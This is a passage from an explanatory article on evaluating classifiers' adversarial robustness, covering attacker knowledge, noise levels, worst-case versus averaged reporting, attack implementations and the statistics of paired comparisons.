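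On this explanation, 0.3 is the noise level at which the attacker could reach that target, and it has no meaning for other models. The value also doesn't quite fit the paper's description. With the stated coefficients of −1 and 2, noise of 0.3 could move the prediction by only 0.67, not 3.5, so the experiment may have used a different scale.

The results also depended on the attacker's goal and on which information was missing. When the goal was to make the predictions four times as variable without moving their average, the partly informed attacker failed at every noise level. But on a small Bayesian neural network that rates wine, an attacker who didn't know the architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. The target was 3 and the starting value was about 1.4. At a noise level of 0.5, an attacker with a third of the training data typically missed the target by 0.73, and one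 who knew only the seven least useful of the 11 inputs missed by 1.36.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested classifiers of medical images at noise levels from 2/255 to 32/255 and found that the gap between attackers with and without full knowledge barely changed. For convolutional networks, success rates stayed between 93% and 94% with full knowledge and between 75% and 79% without it. The attacks with full knowledge were probably already succeeding about as often as they could at 2/255. It is more surprising that a sixteenfold increase in noise made so little difference to the other attacks, and an evaluator who sees this should check that the attacks are using the extra noise.

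### A worked example

Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy, and an evaluator tests it against three attackers at three noise levels. The invented results, in per cent, are:

| Attacker | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defence | 85 | 78 | 60 | 74.3 |
| Has a substitute model | 75 | 60 | 35 | 56.7 |
| Full knowledge | 55 | 25 | 2 | 27.3 |
| Average | 71.7 | 54.3 | 32.3 | 52.8 |

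The average of all nine results is 52.8%, a relative drop of 41% from clean accuracy. This average obscures how badly the model does against an attacker with full knowledge at 8/255, where it gets 2% of the attacked pictures right, a relative drop of 98%.

Reporting the row and column averages isn't enough, because they don't show that full knowledge lowers accuracy by 30 points at 2/255 and by 58 points at 8/255. They also don't give reliable estimates of individual results. For the defence-unaware attacker at 2/255, adding the row and column averages and subtracting the overall average gives 74.3 + 71.7 − 52.8 = 93.2%, which is higher than the model's clean accuracy.

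Now take a second model with 67% clean accuracy:

| Attacker | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defence | 65 | 62 | 55 |
| Has a substitute model | 60 | 55 | 47 |
| Full knowledge | 55 | 46 | 30 |

The second model's overall average is also 52.8%, but its accuracy is 30% in the hardest test, fifteen times the first model's, and 20 percentage points lower than the first model's in the easiest. Almost every operator would prefer one of the two models to the other.

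### Averaging over attackers

An average over attackers and noise levels has the form

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{\varepsilon}P(k,\varepsilon)\,\rho_k(\varepsilon)$$

where ρₖ(ε) is accuracy against attacker k at noise level ε, and P(k, ε) is the probability that an attack comes from that kind of attacker with that limit. The plain average sets all nine probabilities to one-ninth. This says that a third of attackers have full knowledge, and that they are no more likely than anyone else to use large alterations.

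Nobody has measured these probabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could. An operator often can't tell that an attack has succeeded, let alone what the attacker knew. The probabilities would also change over time, because once somebody publishes a successful attack, people who know little about the defence can run it too. The choice of noise levels also weights the average, but the weights on attackers are harder to justify because a defence's success may change who attacks it.

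The result depends heavily on these weights. At 8/255, the first model's average can range from 2% to 60%. If 90% of attackers don't know about the defence, 9% have a substitute and 1% have full knowledge, the average is 57%. If those shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, it is 14%.

A designer can also raise the plain average by testing more weak attackers. Adding a fourth attacker who leaves accuracy at 88%, 86% and 80% raises the first model's average from 52.8% to 60.8%, although the model hasn't changed.

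Reporting the worst case doesn't require estimating how likely each attacker or noise level is, and adding weak attackers to the test can't improve the result. But the worst of all nine results depends on the highest noise level tested, and extending the test to 16/255 would probably reduce it from 2% to zero. It makes more sense to report the worst result at each noise level, which here gives the full-knowledge row of 55%, 25% and 2%.

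The full-knowledge row alone would not distinguish this model at 8/255 from another that might score 2% against all three attackers. An operator who can keep the parameters secret would much prefer this model, which scores 60% and 35% against the other two attackers. Reporting every row lets such an operator use the relevant one. The full-knowledge row should be the main result because it doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. The other rows should appear below it, without an overall average.

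Operators can often choose between models without knowing the exact probability of each kind of attack. Suppose all attacks use a noise level of 8/255 and no attacker uses a substitute model. The first model scores 60% against attackers who don't know about the defence and 2% against fully informed ones, while the second scores 55% and 30%. The first is better on attacked pictures only if more than about 85% of attackers don't know about the defence. An operator may be able to judge whether that is plausible without knowing whether the true share is 40% or 60%.

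### Running the tests

The evaluator should fix the attackers, noise levels, test images and query limits before seeing any results, because with nine combinations to choose from, they could easily find one that makes a defence look better than it is. The noise levels should include some at which the full-knowledge attack only partly succeeds, because a range that starts where the attack already succeeds fully can't show how the gap develops.

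Each result should combine several attacks, and an input should count as robust only if it survives all of them. Carlini and colleagues point out that this also avoids claims such as "A is more robust than B against attack X, but B is more robust against attack Y", which are useless if one attack is weak. For attacker k at noise level ε, with Aₖ the set of attacks open to that attacker, the count is

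$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in A_k,\;\varepsilon'\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{a,\varepsilon'})=y_i\big]$$

where the altered picture is the one that attack a produces at noise level ε′. A success at 2/255 therefore also counts at 4/255 and 8/255. Successes by less informed attackers count in the full-knowledge row too. The evaluator should keep the uncombined results as well, since this way of counting hides the warning signs of a faulty attack, such as an outsider beating an insider.

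Attacks that assume the same attacker knowledge can give very different results. Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 defence that adds random noise inside the network, using three attacks that rely on the model's output scores. At an attack noise level of 8/255, accuracy was 79.7%, 78.7% and 48.6%. An evaluator who tried only the first two attacks would have overstated robustness to this kind of attacker by about 30 percentage points.

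The best attack with full knowledge isn't always the best for transfer. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), which studies malware detection, single-step FGSM transferred better than PGD from a neural network to a random forest (a collection of decision trees) at every noise level. FGSM's best success rate was 52.9%, at a noise level of 0.15, and PGD's was 45.2%, at 0.20. If FGSM outperformed PGD with full knowledge, that would suggest a mistake in the evaluation, but with transfer it may only mean that PGD fitted its alterations too closely to the substitute network.

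### Software and computing effort

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scored it against the best known results.

The two versions of Auto-PGD that scored 90.9% and 26% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm differed mainly in their default number of random starting points. The weaker version used five instead of one, and used up its passes before it could try smaller noise levels. Extra starting points normally help, so that version might do well at a single noise level with more computing time. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 39.1% using the cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 97.0% using the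 difference of logits ratio.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. Many other implementations return the last picture they tried instead of the best one. No attack scored 100%, which is another reason to combine several. In their later paper, Cinà and colleagues add that public libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code.

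If an evaluator uses one library for the full-knowledge attack and another for the transfer attack, the gap between their results may partly reflect the software. Where possible, the evaluator should use the same code to attack the target and the substitute, and should record the software version, the loss function and the number of starting points.

Effort is best measured in passes through the model, because the number of passes per step can vary. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack use two backward passes per step where one would do. Within a row, every model should face the same attacks with the same number of passes. Using equal numbers across rows would be unfair to outsiders, since query-based attacks often need more than 100,000 queries, far more than gradient attacks do. Each attacker should continue until more effort stops helping or it reaches the stated query limit.

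### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Testing on a limited number of pictures adds random error. For an accuracy p measured on N pictures, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 50% accuracy, this margin is ±3.1 points with 1,000 pictures, the number Dong and colleagues used for ImageNet, and ±1.0 point with 10,000. The 2% in the worked example would have a margin of about ±0.9 points with 1,000 pictures. If an attack leaves no correct answers among 1,000 pictures, the accuracy on all such pictures could still be as high as about 0.3%.

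With nine results, the chance that at least one true value lies outside its interval could be as high as 45%. Widening the margin at 50% accuracy from 3.1 to 4.4 points keeps that chance below 5%. These margins don't account for the error that a weak attack would introduce.

Comparing two models on the same pictures can greatly reduce the error. Suppose one gets 500 of 1,000 attacked pictures right and the other gets 530. If the evaluator had tested them on separate samples, the difference of 3 points would have a margin of ±4.4, so it could easily be due to chance. On the same pictures, what matters is how often the models disagree. Let b be the number of pictures that only the first gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The standard error of the difference is

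$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

If b is 40 and c is 70, the standard error is 1.04 points, and the interval for the second model's lead runs from about 1 to 5 points. If b is 235 and c is 265, the standard error is 2.2 points, and testing both models on the same pictures has not reduced it. Papers that compare models should therefore report b and c, or publish the result for every picture so that readers can count them.

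Wang and colleagues go further and test only on 500 pictures that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. This stops ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. But it also removes pictures that are difficult for any of the systems, so adding one poor classifier changes the test set for all the others. Accuracy on such a subset isn't comparable with the robust accuracies on a leaderboard, so an evaluator who uses one should also report results on the full test set.
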